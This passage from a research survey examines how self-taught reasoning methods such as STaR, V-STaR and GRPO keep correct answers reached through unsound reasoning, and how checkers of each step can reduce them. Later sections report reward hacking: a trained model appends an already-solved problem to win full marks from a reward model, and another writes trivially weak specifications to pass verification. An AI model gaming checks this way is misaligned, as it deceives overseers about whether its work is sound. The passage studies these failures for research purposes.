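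*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this transfer part of the objective. It trains a second model to write the hints and measures how strongly the correct attempts depend on them. The hint writer scores highest when its hints lead to both right and wrong attempts and the right ones don't depend heavily on the hint. The paper reports better results than GRPO and earlier hint-based methods on several benchmarks.

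*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a simpler safeguard. The first pass through the data has no hints. If every attempt at a question fails, the next pass reveals an initial portion of the reference solution, and later passes adjust the amount according to the model's success. The paper describes the hinted attempt as a draw from a proposal distribution, and the method keeps it only if its reward is higher than that of every unhinted attempt at the same question. With rewards of 0 and 1, the method keeps a hinted attempt only if it is correct and all the unhinted ones failed, which is STaR's rule with more than one unhinted try. Neither rule corrects the proportions among correct rationales.

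## Correct answers reached through wrong reasoning

The training methods described so far check the answer, or the model's probability of giving it, but not whether the rationale's steps are valid. A rationale is sound if its steps are correct and support the answer. A false positive is an unsound rationale that reaches the correct answer. Rationale B in the cake example is a false positive because it adds trays to cakes.

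### Why exact inference keeps them

Exact posterior inference also keeps false positives, so they are not just a side effect of crude sampling. After one exact update in the cake example, the model assigns probability 2/3 to A and 1/3 to B. Its log-likelihood is then log 1 = 0, the highest possible value, so further rounds change nothing.

The likelihood would be the same if the model always wrote rationale A or always wrote rationale B. The question and its answer therefore don't show which rationale is better, and the split between them comes entirely from the untrained model. Rejection sampling, a long Markov chain and properly weighted hinted samples all target the same probability of 1/3 for B. If a cruder method happened to favour A, replacing it with a more exact one would put more of B into the training data.

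### What other questions can correct

Training favours sound reasoning mainly because the model uses the same parameters for every question. Suppose the model has the same probabilities of multiplying, adding or counting a single tray on every cake question. A second question asks about 3 trays of 4 cakes. Multiplying gives the correct answer, 12, while adding gives 7 and counting one tray gives 4.

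On the second question, the posterior puts all its probability on multiplying. If both questions count equally, the M-step averages the two posteriors, which gives 5/6 to multiplying and 1/6 to adding. Adding then halves with each later round, starting with a fall to 1/12. More generally, if adding gives the right answer on a fraction f of the questions, each later round multiplies its probability by f. If adding works on only one question in 100, it has probability 1/3 in the first question's posterior but makes up 1/300 of the model's attempts after one round.

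This correction depends on the unsound pattern failing somewhere in the training data, and some patterns rarely fail. A model that divides both sides of an equation by x without checking that x isn't zero will still get most problems right, so f is close to 1. A large model can also learn exceptions, such as adding on the 2-by-2 question and multiplying elsewhere, and then the second question doesn't correct its reasoning on the first. Memorizing an answer is an extreme case, because the memory applies to only one question.

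The correction also fails if the model can't carry out the sound method on the questions where the shortcut gives wrong answers. The filter then discards those questions because neither method answers them correctly, and the remaining questions may be the ones where the shortcut works.

### The unsound share of kept rationales

A short calculation gives the share of false positives that pass the answer filter. Let s be the probability that the model writes a sound rationale, and assume that a sound rationale always reaches the correct answer. Let g be the probability that an unsound rationale is right. Out of all attempts, a fraction s passes with sound reasoning and a fraction (1−s)g passes with unsound reasoning. The unsound share of the kept rationales is therefore

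(1−s)g / (s + (1−s)g)

In the cake example, s is 0.10 and g is 0.05/0.90, or about 0.056, which gives 0.05/0.15 = 1/3, as before.

| Chance of a sound rationale, s | Unsound share, g = 0.5 (yes or no) | Unsound share, g = 0.2 (five options) | Unsound share, g = 0.01 (open answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 54% | 32% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 79% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 95% | 50% |

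Keeping only rationales that reach the correct answer multiplies the odds that a rationale is unsound by g, the chance that unsound reasoning reaches that answer. On yes-or-no questions this only halves the odds, so a model that reasons soundly 30% of the time still trains on more unsound rationales than sound ones. *CHAMP* (2024) examined four language models' full solutions to competition-level maths problems and found that accuracy was much lower when the whole solution had to be right, not just the final answer. Wrong reasoning was especially likely to reach a correct answer on yes-or-no questions.

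The bottom row applies to hard questions, where sound reasoning is rare. If one attempt in a hundred is sound, and one in a hundred unsound attempts still reaches the right answer, about half of the kept rationales are unsound. Extra sampling and log-likelihood weighting both give these questions more influence on training. A hint can increase the unsound share by raising g, since the model can then reach the answer without good reasoning.

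The formula does not account for mistakes in the answer key. In the CommonsenseQA question about Billy, for instance, a sensible argument for "airport" fails the check because the key lists a different answer.

Treating g as the chance of a lucky guess can also underestimate it, because a model may know the answer, or work it out internally, without using the steps it has written. GPT-J reached 76.3% accuracy on addition after training to give sums with no written working. A model with that ability could write a meaningless scratchpad and still follow it with the correct sum.

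### The evidence from STaR

Higher temperatures harmed STaR's addition runs, and Zelikman and colleagues saw the scratchpads become meaningless. Correct answers with wrong reasoning may explain the harm. A model is unlikely to guess a five-digit sum by luck, but if it had partly learned to produce sums directly, the filter would have accepted nonsense scratchpads and training would have reinforced them. Zelikman and colleagues didn't test this explanation or report how many false positives each temperature produced.

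"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" includes an appendix that sorts the model's bad arguments on CommonsenseQA, all of which end in the correct answer. Many are circular. When asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that learning about science would increase knowledge, so the answer was "increased knowledge". When asked what happened to a singer whose foot caught on a wire, it first stated that the answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble, then chose "stumble".

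Some rationales contain true statements that don't support the answer. When asked where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs home, the model's only argument for "tree" was that squirrels are not small dogs. In other cases it gave no argument. When some training examples included hints, the model learned to rely on them. On the question about Billy, it argued that people can wait for flights at an airport and then concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station."

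Zelikman and colleagues also ran a small test with human raters on 50 questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both with few-shot prompting and after STaR training without rationalization. For each question, they took GPT-J's two rationales and a human-written one from the dataset by Rajani and colleagues. Twenty crowdworkers each ranked the three rationales for ten questions. They were 30% more likely to rank STaR's rationale above the few-shot one than the reverse (p = 0.039).

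That result suggests that training made the rationales more convincing, but it doesn't establish that they were sound. The raters were told that the answer was correct and asked how well each explanation justified it. Nobody marked individual steps as right or wrong, and the best of three explanations can still be a bad one. The raters were also 74% more likely to prefer STaR's rationales to the human ones. Zelikman and colleagues don't take this as evidence of human-level reasoning, because many of the human explanations were very poor. For example, one sentence about rivers and valleys appears more than 400 times in one version of the dataset they came from.

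In some of the rated examples, training made the reasoning worse. On a question about the result of instituting civil action, the few-shot model wrote that civil action leads to a lawsuit. The STaR-trained model gave the same answer, "going to court", but wrote that people who go to court are likely to feel hurt. On a question about the opposite of remembering, the trained model wrote that the answer must be "a feeling which would cause someone to not remember something". This wording closely resembles a worked example about divorce in the prompt, where the answer was a feeling. In other cases the trained model's rationale was better. The few-shot model wrote that the king's castle is where he feels safe, while the trained model gave the general reason that castles are places where kings feel safe.

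Phan and colleagues were less worried about false positives, and TRICE improved on most tasks despite them. They suggest that a stronger starting model helps, which fits the formula because a higher s lowers the unsound share. But TRICE's improvement was in answer accuracy, which false positives can also raise.

### Rates measured by human graders

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared training methods in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, an early study that graded models' reasoning as well as their answers. They used a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. For each trained model, human raters checked 200 solutions with correct final answers and marked the first major mistake in each, if there was one. A major mistake was a step that stated something false or that one would have to undo to reach a correct solution.

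| Training of the 70-billion-parameter model | Wrong final answers (%) | Correct answers with a reasoning error (%) | Range across raters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt, then training on its own correct attempts | 23.5 | 19.8 | 7.9–31.7 |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3 | 11.4 | 4.8–18.0 |
| Imitating human solutions, then training on its own correct attempts | 20.2 | 12.1 | 4.6–19.6 |

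The few-shot version follows STaR without hints, except that it samples 96 attempts per problem at temperature 1. Its answers were almost as accurate as those of the model trained on human solutions, but its reasoning contained more errors. The low end of each range counts an error only if both raters found one, and the high end counts it if either did. The ranges overlap considerably, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

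One of the faulty solutions concerns Tyrion, who changes his face mask twice on each of three outings a day. The question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly calculated 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get 12. An answer filter can't discourage this nonsensical statement because the arithmetic and final answer are still correct.

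False positives are more common on harder problems. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimated an average false-positive rate of 8% for a 62-billion-parameter model on the MATH competition dataset, ranging from below 5% on the easiest problems to 30% on the hardest. The paper also examined problems where majority voting failed and only one of 256 samples had the correct answer, and estimated that about 30% of those correct samples were false positives. In the formula, s is very low on such problems, so unsound successes make up a larger share.

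Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, found a much steeper rise with difficulty. They collected solutions from twelve open models and had experts with doctoral-level mathematical training look for the earliest wrong step. Among solutions with correct answers, the share containing an error was:

- 3.5% on GSM8K
- 18.8% on MATH
- 32.2% on OlympiadBench
- 51.8% on Omni-MATH, another set of olympiad-level problems

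No model was much worse than the others, and every model's rate was higher on harder problems. The team kept a solution only if at least three experts agreed on where the error was, or that there was none. This excluded about 30% of all solutions, so the percentages leave out the most debatable cases. Missing justifications also counted as errors, so a rate of 51.8% doesn't mean that half of the correct answers were lucky.

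The answer filter works best on easy problems, where the model has the least left to learn. The models' solutions on the harder datasets would be the most useful training data for a self-taught reasoner, but they are also more likely to pass the filter with flawed reasoning. If the filter had collected training data from Omni-MATH, about half of the solutions it kept would have contained a mistake despite reaching the correct answer.

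Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* whether more computation at test time reduces false positives, meaning correct answers reached through wrong reasoning. They graded solutions from Llama and Qwen models by hand, using a looser standard that ignored small mistakes with no effect on the answer. False positives persisted whether the models chose among many solutions by voting, by a learned score or by searching step by step.

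Wang and colleagues found the greatest inflation in pass@N, which equals the chance that a rejection sampler limited to N attempts finds something to train on. A larger N brings more questions into the training data, but some enter only through a false positive. They conclude that self-improvement has a lower ceiling than automatic scores suggest.

### How wrong reasoning gets the right answer

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen3-4B-Base after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Four annotators reviewed its solutions on four maths benchmarks and sorted the false positives into six types.

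| Type of false positive | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected conditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming the rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing x = 1003 after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral when the largest one happens to be | 18 |
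| Irrelevant errors | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Training on other questions should correct some of these types more than others. Cancelling matching digits fails on nearly all other fractions, so answer-based training should discourage it. Neglecting a condition, the most common type, rarely leads to a wrong answer, so this training should do little to correct it. Testing a few cases and guessing the rule often finds the right answer without proving it, so answer-based training may well encourage it.

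Miracle steps are the hardest to explain, because the correct result appears without any working that leads to it. Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could produce the answers without reasoning by having it write only a final answer and collecting its 64 most probable candidates. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

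For problems where the model had written a miracle step, the correct answer was among the 64 candidates 83% of the time, compared with 63% for the other types. The model's single best guess would be right much less often. Mang and colleagues think that the model memorized some of the answers during pretraining, but they call the link a correlation because the model could also be using cues in the question to narrow down the possibilities. Either way, g can be far higher than chance even when the set of possible answers is large, and a reward for the final answer reinforces the shortcut as much as a real derivation.

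Stronger models also make these errors. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but only through unsound reasoning, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. Unsound reasoning accounted for 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These counts don't estimate how often the models reason badly in general, because they are small and the questions were selected for being easy to get right by bad reasoning.

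### Whether answer-only training raises or lowers the rate

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding only the answer makes sound reasoning more common. Their proof concerns an attempt's advantage, the normalized reward that GRPO uses, with σ as the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Let α be the probability that a sound rationale reaches the correct answer, which the formula above set to 1. For a large group of attempts, the average advantages are

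sound rationales: (1−s)(α−g)/σ

unsound rationales: −s(α−g)/σ

If α is greater than g, the average is positive for sound rationales and negative for unsound ones, so training should shift probability towards sound reasoning.

Training can make false positives more probable even when the average advantage of unsound rationales is negative. In the cake example, the average reward is 0.15 and σ is about 0.357. A and B earn the same reward, so both have an advantage of +2.38, and training makes both more probable. C has an advantage of −0.42. The average over the unsound rationales B and C is −0.26, as the theorem predicts, but only because C is so much more common than B.

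As C disappears, g rises from 0.056 towards 1, since B is the only unsound rationale left. This closes the gap α−g, and learning stops. Over the whole process, an exact update raises the chance of a sound rationale from 0.10 to 0.67 but leaves the unsound share of correct answers at one third. Wen and colleagues expect g to fall during training as the model loses its spurious habits. Other questions could cause this, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. They also acknowledge that α may not always exceed g, and that when it doesn't, training can reinforce the wrong reasoning.

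Their experiments use a stricter version of pass@K called CoT-Pass@K, which requires at least one attempt among K to have both a correct answer and correct reasoning. If a model makes G attempts and D of them meet both conditions, the estimate is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G−D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts out of n. Ordinary pass@K uses the number of correct answers instead of D. For example, if 4 of 16 attempts have the correct answer but only one of those is sound, pass@4 is 73% and CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

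Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning that rewarded only final answers. The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@K as K grew, and sometimes overtook it. But the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which appeared too late to be in the base model's training data. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a benchmark with many physics problems.

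They also repeated the training and tracked the share of correct answers with correct reasoning, which is one minus the false-positive rate. This share rose from the first steps and kept rising, both on questions that the base model had solved at least once in 64 attempts and on those it hadn't. This is the most direct evidence that answer-only training can lower the false-positive rate. But the improvement was slow. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, answer accuracy rose faster than the quality of the reasoning.

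These measurements depend on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that read each solution several times. Wen and colleagues checked some of its decisions by hand and reported results under strict and lenient voting rules. Errors matter more at large K, because a single wrongly approved solution counts as a success. If a problem has 20 false positives, a judge that approves 5% of them on average has a 64% chance of approving at least one. Repeated readings help only if the judge doesn't make the same mistake each time. Training might also make solutions look more rigorous to the judge without making them more rigorous.

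Results from other studies are less encouraging. Uesato and colleagues had people grade a model trained to imitate human solutions, before and after answer-only training. The share of correct answers with reasoning errors went from 11.4% to 12.1%, which isn't a statistically significant change. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) compared models of different accuracy, using a trained evaluator instead of people. The false-positive rate fell at first as accuracy increased, then levelled off at about 20%.

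False positives remained common in Mang and colleagues' answer-trained model. Given 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem, it found a solution whose reasoning passed a check for only 26.7% of problems. The reported gap between the standard and verified scores was 31.2 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the reasoning, and its decisions agreed well with those of human experts. But the comparison doesn't include the model before training, so it can't show whether training raised or lowered the false-positive rate.

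The evidence doesn't support a general claim that answer-only training makes reasoning less sound. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that it made a large model's reasoning sounder on competition maths, while the human grading on GSM8K shows no clear change. Maths may also suit answer-only training better than other domains do. Uesato and colleagues point out that wrong steps in maths usually lead to wrong answers, which may not be true in other domains.

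The number of unsound rationales in the training data can rise even as their share of correct answers falls. Suppose a model answers correctly in 20% of attempts, and 40% of those correct answers come from unsound reasoning. The filter keeps 8 unsound rationales per 100 attempts. If training raises accuracy to 80% and cuts the unsound share to 20%, the filter keeps 16.

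## Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

The answer filter can't separate rationale A from rationale B because both have the same likelihood. A checker that also examines the reasoning changes the likelihood, as Dohan and colleagues proposed with their verdict on each thought. Let v(z) be the probability that the checker accepts rationale z. Conditioning on a correct answer and an acceptance gives

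p(z|x,y,accepted) = p(z|x) c(z,y) v(z) / S

where S is the sum of the numerator over all rationales. In the cake example, suppose the checker accepts A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.2.

| Rationale | Prior × check c | Acceptance v | Product | Posterior with checker | Posterior without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
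| C | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B's share falls from 1/3 to 1/10, and the share of attempts that survive falls from 15% to 10%. Unlike the answer filter alone, the checker keeps reducing B's share in later rounds, to 2.4% after the second and 0.5% after the third.

Only the ratio of the two acceptance rates affects the mixture. Halving B's acceptance rate would cut B's share after one round to about 5%, while accepting A every time would cut it only to 9%. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) similarly argues that when a step checker rejects a correct step, it mainly slows the search, but when it accepts a wrong one, it can reinforce bad reasoning.

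### Verifiers trained on answer labels

STaR throws away failed attempts. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used them to train a second model, the verifier, which scores a complete solution to a given question. In each of three rounds, the current generator wrote 16 solutions per problem, and a program checked their final answers, or ran test cases for code. The next generator trained on the correct solutions, and the verifier trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution.

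In one of their problems, Andy walks 50 metres from home to school, comes home, and then goes to the market, for a total of 140 metres. One solution subtracts both school trips and correctly puts the market 40 metres from home. The other subtracts only one trip and gets 90. The verifier learns to prefer the first through direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

−log σ(r(z⁺) − r(z⁻)), with r(z) = β log [V(z|x) / G(z|x)]

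Here z⁺ is the correct solution, z⁻ the incorrect one, V the verifier, G a fixed reference model, σ the logistic function and β a constant. The loss falls as the ratio of V's probability to G's rises for correct solutions relative to incorrect ones. At test time, the generator writes many solutions and the program returns the one with the highest probability under V.

With Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, the solution the verifier scored highest out of 64 was correct on maths problems 6 to 17 percentage points more often than answers from earlier self-training and verification methods. The self-training baselines answered only once, so part of that gain comes from having 64 attempts. Hosseini and colleagues also used the verifier to filter training data for programming problems, keeping up to eight of the highest-scoring correct solutions out of 64. They saw no substantial gain,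 but they tried this on only one task.

This may be because the labels count both A and B as correct, so the training data pairs A with C and B with C, but never A with B. A verifier that fits these labels perfectly has v(z) = c(z,y), so using it multiplies the likelihood by c a second time, which changes nothing.

Such a verifier can separate A from B only through what it learns from other questions, so it tends to miss the same errors that answer-based training misses, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero. A verifier may also ignore the steps, solve the problem itself and compare the answers. In two case studies in *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), an answer-trained reward model's scores fluctuated from step to step and did not match where the reasoning went wrong.

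### When guessing is right half the time

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) applied STaR to a task with only two possible answers. The model reads a request and two responses, writes a rationale, and picks one response as better. The label is the preference recorded in the dataset. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked the preferred response about two thirds of the time on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 61,000 pairs.

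Suppose sound rationales always pick the preferred response and unsound ones do so half the time. An accuracy of two thirds then means one third of the rationales are sound, one third are unsound but reach the right answer, and one third are unsound and reach the wrong one. Half of the rationales that pass the answer filter would be unsound.

Mahan and colleagues trained three main variants that write rationales. The filtered variant trained on rationales that ended in the correct choice. For the rationalized variant, a prompt named the better response and asked why it was better. The preference-trained variant used DPO on pairs of rationales, one ending in the correct choice and one in the wrong choice, so it learned from failures as TRICE does. Each variant trained for three rounds, and the table gives accuracy after the first and third, by majority vote over 32 rationales. None of the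 variants trained on RewardBench, a separate benchmark.

| Accuracy (%), round 1 → round 3 | UltraFeedback | RewardBench, after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract | RewardBench, after UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 68.6 → 67.4 | 77.3 → 77.1 | 75.0 → 80.1 | 74.2 → 72.0 |
| Rationalized | 73.1 → 73.2 | 75.8 → 69.5 | 85.1 → 90.8 | 68.6 → 58.2 |
| Preference-trained | 71.3 → 73.6 | 81.3 → 82.6 | 86.5 → 90.2 | 78.0 → 79.2 |

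Filtering had almost no effect on UltraFeedback, where the untrained model scored 67.8%. It helped on UltraInteract, a set of maths, code and logic comparisons where the untrained model scored 68.8%. Preference training did much better with the same labels, so its advantage came from how it used them, including by learning from the failures, and not from a better check on the reasoning.

The rationalized variant did as well as the preference-trained one on its own test sets but got worse on RewardBench with every round. After training on UltraInteract, it scored 58.2%, not far above guessing. Mahan and colleagues suggest that this is because the explanations differ too much from what the model would write unaided. Another experiment partly supports this explanation. A model trained for one round on GPT-4's rationales scored 69.6% on RewardBench, and two further rounds on its own rationales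 raised this to 78.3%. But after a first round on rationales from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, further self-training lowered the score from 77.1% to 63.4%.

The learning rate is another possible cause. The rationalized variant used a rate 20 times that of the other two, and the paper doesn't test the effect of this difference. It also measures only which response the models chose, so it can't show whether any variant reasoned more soundly.

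### Checking each step

A process reward model takes a question and the first few steps of a solution and returns a score for those steps. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a step is an error if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before, and the score is the probability that the steps so far contain an error. Later steps build on the first error, so the main task is to find it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use the same name for models that estimate the chance of reaching the correct answer.

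The two quantities can be very different. In the cake example, the weak model usually goes wrong after A's sound opening but never after B's unsound one, so a model that predicts eventual success would score B's opening far higher.

This confusion affects training because a common way to label steps automatically is to continue the solution several times from each step and count the correct answers. A wrong step then gets credit whenever a later step repairs it, as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) explains. The paper uses a language model to find continuations that explicitly correct the step, and counts those as failures. B would still pass, because nothing in it corrects the addition. People can label steps directly, but according to *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025), their labels are expensive and annotators often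 disagree. That paper trains its step checker on formal problems, where a program can label every step, and reports that this training also helps the checker judge reasoning in ordinary language.

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tested a check on reasoning steps as a filter in a loop similar to STaR. The check used fixed rules instead of a trained reward model. For each solution with a correct answer, a program recalculated the arithmetic it could find and required at least 80% of it to be right. It also looked for quantities that changed without explanation and for impossible values, such as a negative number of people. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions per GSM8K problem in each of five rounds.

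| Filter | Solutions kept in round 1 (%) | GSM8K after round 1 (%) | After round 3 (%) | After round 5 (%) | MATH-500 after round 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one random solution per problem) | 12.5 | 82.1 | 78.1 | 73.2 | 41.4 |
| Most common answer | 80 | 84.0 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 48.0 |
| Correct answer | 78 | 84.8 | 86.6 | 85.8 | 46.2 |
| Correct answer and step check | 52 | 84.2 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 51.2 |

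The model started at 80.5% on GSM8K and 45.5% on MATH-500. Accuracy levelled off after two or three rounds with the answer filter but kept rising with the step check. A difference of 5.2 points on 1,319 test problems is too large to be sampling error in the test set.

It is less clear that sounder reasoning caused the difference. The step check rejected 34% of the solutions with correct answers, and Zhang calls these lucky guesses. The experts in ProcessBench found errors in only 3.5% of GSM8K solutions with correct answers, though those came from other models. Some rejected solutions may be sound. For example, a long rationale that abandons one approach and starts again could easily give the same quantity two values. The paper reports a false rejection rate of 1.8% to 3.5% from a manual audit of 100 rejected solutions, but these can't be shares of 100 solutions, and it doesn't explain what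 they are shares of.

The comparison also lacks a version that discards a random third of the correct solutions, and it does not separate better reasoning from shorter answers. The test limited answers to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off many of the untrained model's solutions, so some of the improvement could come from learning to finish sooner.

The rules would not catch rationale B, because its arithmetic, 2 + 2 = 4, is correct. The mistake is in adding at all. The solution claiming that "there are 2 days in a day" would probably pass for the same reason. Solutions with no recognizable arithmetic automatically pass the arithmetic part of the check, and they made up about 22% of the solutions with correct answers in the first round.

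Zhang also used the step check to build pairs that V-STaR lacks, in which both solutions have the correct answer but only one passes the check. After DPO on 4,426 such pairs, the model ranked the passing solution higher 63% of the time, up from 46%. Final accuracy on GSM8K was 91.2%, almost the same as without DPO.

### Formal proofs

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs. A proof is a series of commands called tactics, and Lean accepts it only if the tactics establish the stated theorem. *Lean-STaR* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2024) added a thought in ordinary language before each tactic and treated it as a latent variable. GPT-4 was shown the correct tactics and wrote the first 52,438 thoughts, which is rationalization by a stronger model. A model trained on these thoughts wrote its own thoughts and tactics, and was then trained further on the proofs that Lean accepted.

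A model that wrote only tactics solved 29.5% of the formal maths problems in the miniF2F benchmark, given 32 attempts at each. Training on GPT-4's thoughts raised this to 32.8%, and two rounds of self-training raised it to 34.8%.

Lean checks the tactics but not the thoughts. In one example from Lin and colleagues, the thought contains a calculation error, but the proof is valid because a Lean tactic does the calculation. They present this as a benefit of combining a language model with Lean, and it is a benefit for proving theorems. But the thought is still a false positive, and training on the proof makes the model more likely to write that incorrect thought.

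Checking a rationale formally requires a formal version of each step. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write a short record alongside each step of a logic problem. The record contains the new conclusion in formal notation, the rule used, and the earlier statements the conclusion depends on. A prover then checks whether the conclusion follows from those statements. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is correct but some step fails, and 0.1 if only the format is right.

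The training data were 769 true-or-false problems from ProverQA, a set of generated logic problems. The baseline was training that rewarded only the answer and the format. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the reasoning was valid.

| Hard problems from ProverQA | Correct answer (%) | Correct answer and valid reasoning (%) | Valid share of correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
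| Untrained | 46.0 | 9.0 | 20 |
| Answer reward | 91.3 | 22.0 | 24 |
| Answer and step reward | 93.0 | 76.1 | 82 |

Answer-only training doubled accuracy but hardly changed the share of correct answers with valid reasoning. The step reward raised that share from 24% to 82% without lowering accuracy, and from 14% to 61% on a harder set of new problems. This experiment is the section's clearest evidence that a check can make a self-trained model's reasoning sounder, because the judge was not the checker used in training. The judge can still make mistakes, and the answer filter works especially badly on logic problems with only two possible answers.

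Unsound reasoning can still become more probable early in training because it earns a reward of 0.3. In the cake example, if the prover accepts A and rejects B, the average reward is 0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.20. GRPO, the training method that Chen and colleagues used, then makes B more probable because its reward is above this average. Once A is common enough to push the average above 0.3, training makes B less probable.

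Formal checking fails mainly in the translation between ordinary language and formal notation. When Chen and colleagues asked the model for complete Lean proofs instead of short records, only 13.8% of its outputs on the hard problems earned the full reward. The proofs that worked often consisted of one general-purpose command unrelated to the written reasoning. Even with the records, the formal statements may omit part of the written argument. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, describes a related problem in program verification, where a model can pass by writing a specification so weak that meeting it proves nothing useful.

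The task's rules can also differ from the prover's. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025), Lean's results matched 99.0% of a benchmark's labels when the conclusion followed from the premises. But the benchmark treats a statement as false if nothing implies it, and Lean can't refute a statement just because a proof is missing. The system therefore uses a separate logic program for those cases.

### Agreement between attempts

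Self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several attempts, needs neither a trained checker nor an answer key. In the cake example, C's answer of 2 would win with 85% of the votes. Hosseini and colleagues give a similar case. Wendi's 20 chickens each need 3 cups of feed a day, or 60 cups in total, and she has already given them 15 and 25 cups. The verifier picked a solution that subtracts the 40 cups already given from 60 to get 20. Most of the generator's solutions divided the 40 cups by 20 chickens and answered 2.

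Even when the majority answer is right, voting doesn't test the reasoning, since A and B give the same answer. In Zhang's experiment, filtering by the most common answer gave nearly the same GSM8K results as filtering by the correct answer, so agreement could replace the answer key there, but it couldn't replace checking the steps. Chen and colleagues likewise found that sampling more solutions and voting did not make an answer-trained model's reasoning more valid. More samples did help when they instead picked a solution the prover had accepted.

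Changing the question is a better test of the reasoning. Adding gives the wrong answer to the question about 3 trays of 4 cakes, so a checker that knew the right answer could reject B. This works only if the model uses the same method on both questions. If it solves the second question afresh, a correct answer is little evidence about the first rationale. To keep the method the same, the program could put the first rationale in the prompt and ask the model to follow it with the new numbers. The checker would still miss an error such as dividing by x without ruling out zero, unless the new question made x zero.

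### Training against a fallible checker

Repeated training makes the rationales that the checker accepts most often more likely, including those it accepts by mistake. Suppose the weak model also writes a nonsensical rationale D one time in a thousand. D ends in the correct answer, and the checker always accepts it. At first, D is a hundredth as likely as A. Each exact round of training multiplies D's odds against A by 1/0.9, so D becomes more likely than A after 44 rounds. Filtering on the answer alone would leave the ratio at one to a hundred.

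*ScalePRM* (2025) reports a much faster failure in reinforcement learning with reward models that write out their evaluations. The model being trained learned to attempt the given problem and then append a different problem that was already solved. The reward model gave the whole text full marks, although the original problem was unsolved. With two reward models trained to check reasoning steps, the training reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps. With a third, trained to judge only the outcome, training seemed normal until about step 400 and then collapsed.

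The paper's remedy was to require exactly one final answer with no text after it, and to base the reward on the steps as well as the overall verdict. With these changes, the best version outperformed training with the true answers on every benchmark tested. But the format rule blocks only this trick. Keeping the answer check, which makes the likelihood c(z,y) v(z) instead of v(z), would block any trick that leaves the original problem unsolved, but it wouldn't stop D.

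Using the checker only at test time avoids training the generator to exploit it, but selection can still pick wrong solutions that the checker scores too highly. V-STaR's lead over majority voting shrank slightly beyond 64 candidates. With more candidates, at least one wrong solution is more likely to get a very high score.

Benchmarks for step checkers may not reveal these weaknesses. *LeanPRM* (2026), which trains a checker for proofs in ordinary language, lists three benchmarks: ProcessBench for finding the first error, PRMBench for specific kinds of failure, and Hard2Verify for proofs that are difficult to judge. A benchmark with a fixed set of solutions can measure how often a checker accepts ordinary mistakes, but a model trained against that checker may learn to make mistakes that the benchmark doesn't contain.

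## Whether the trained rationales explain the answers

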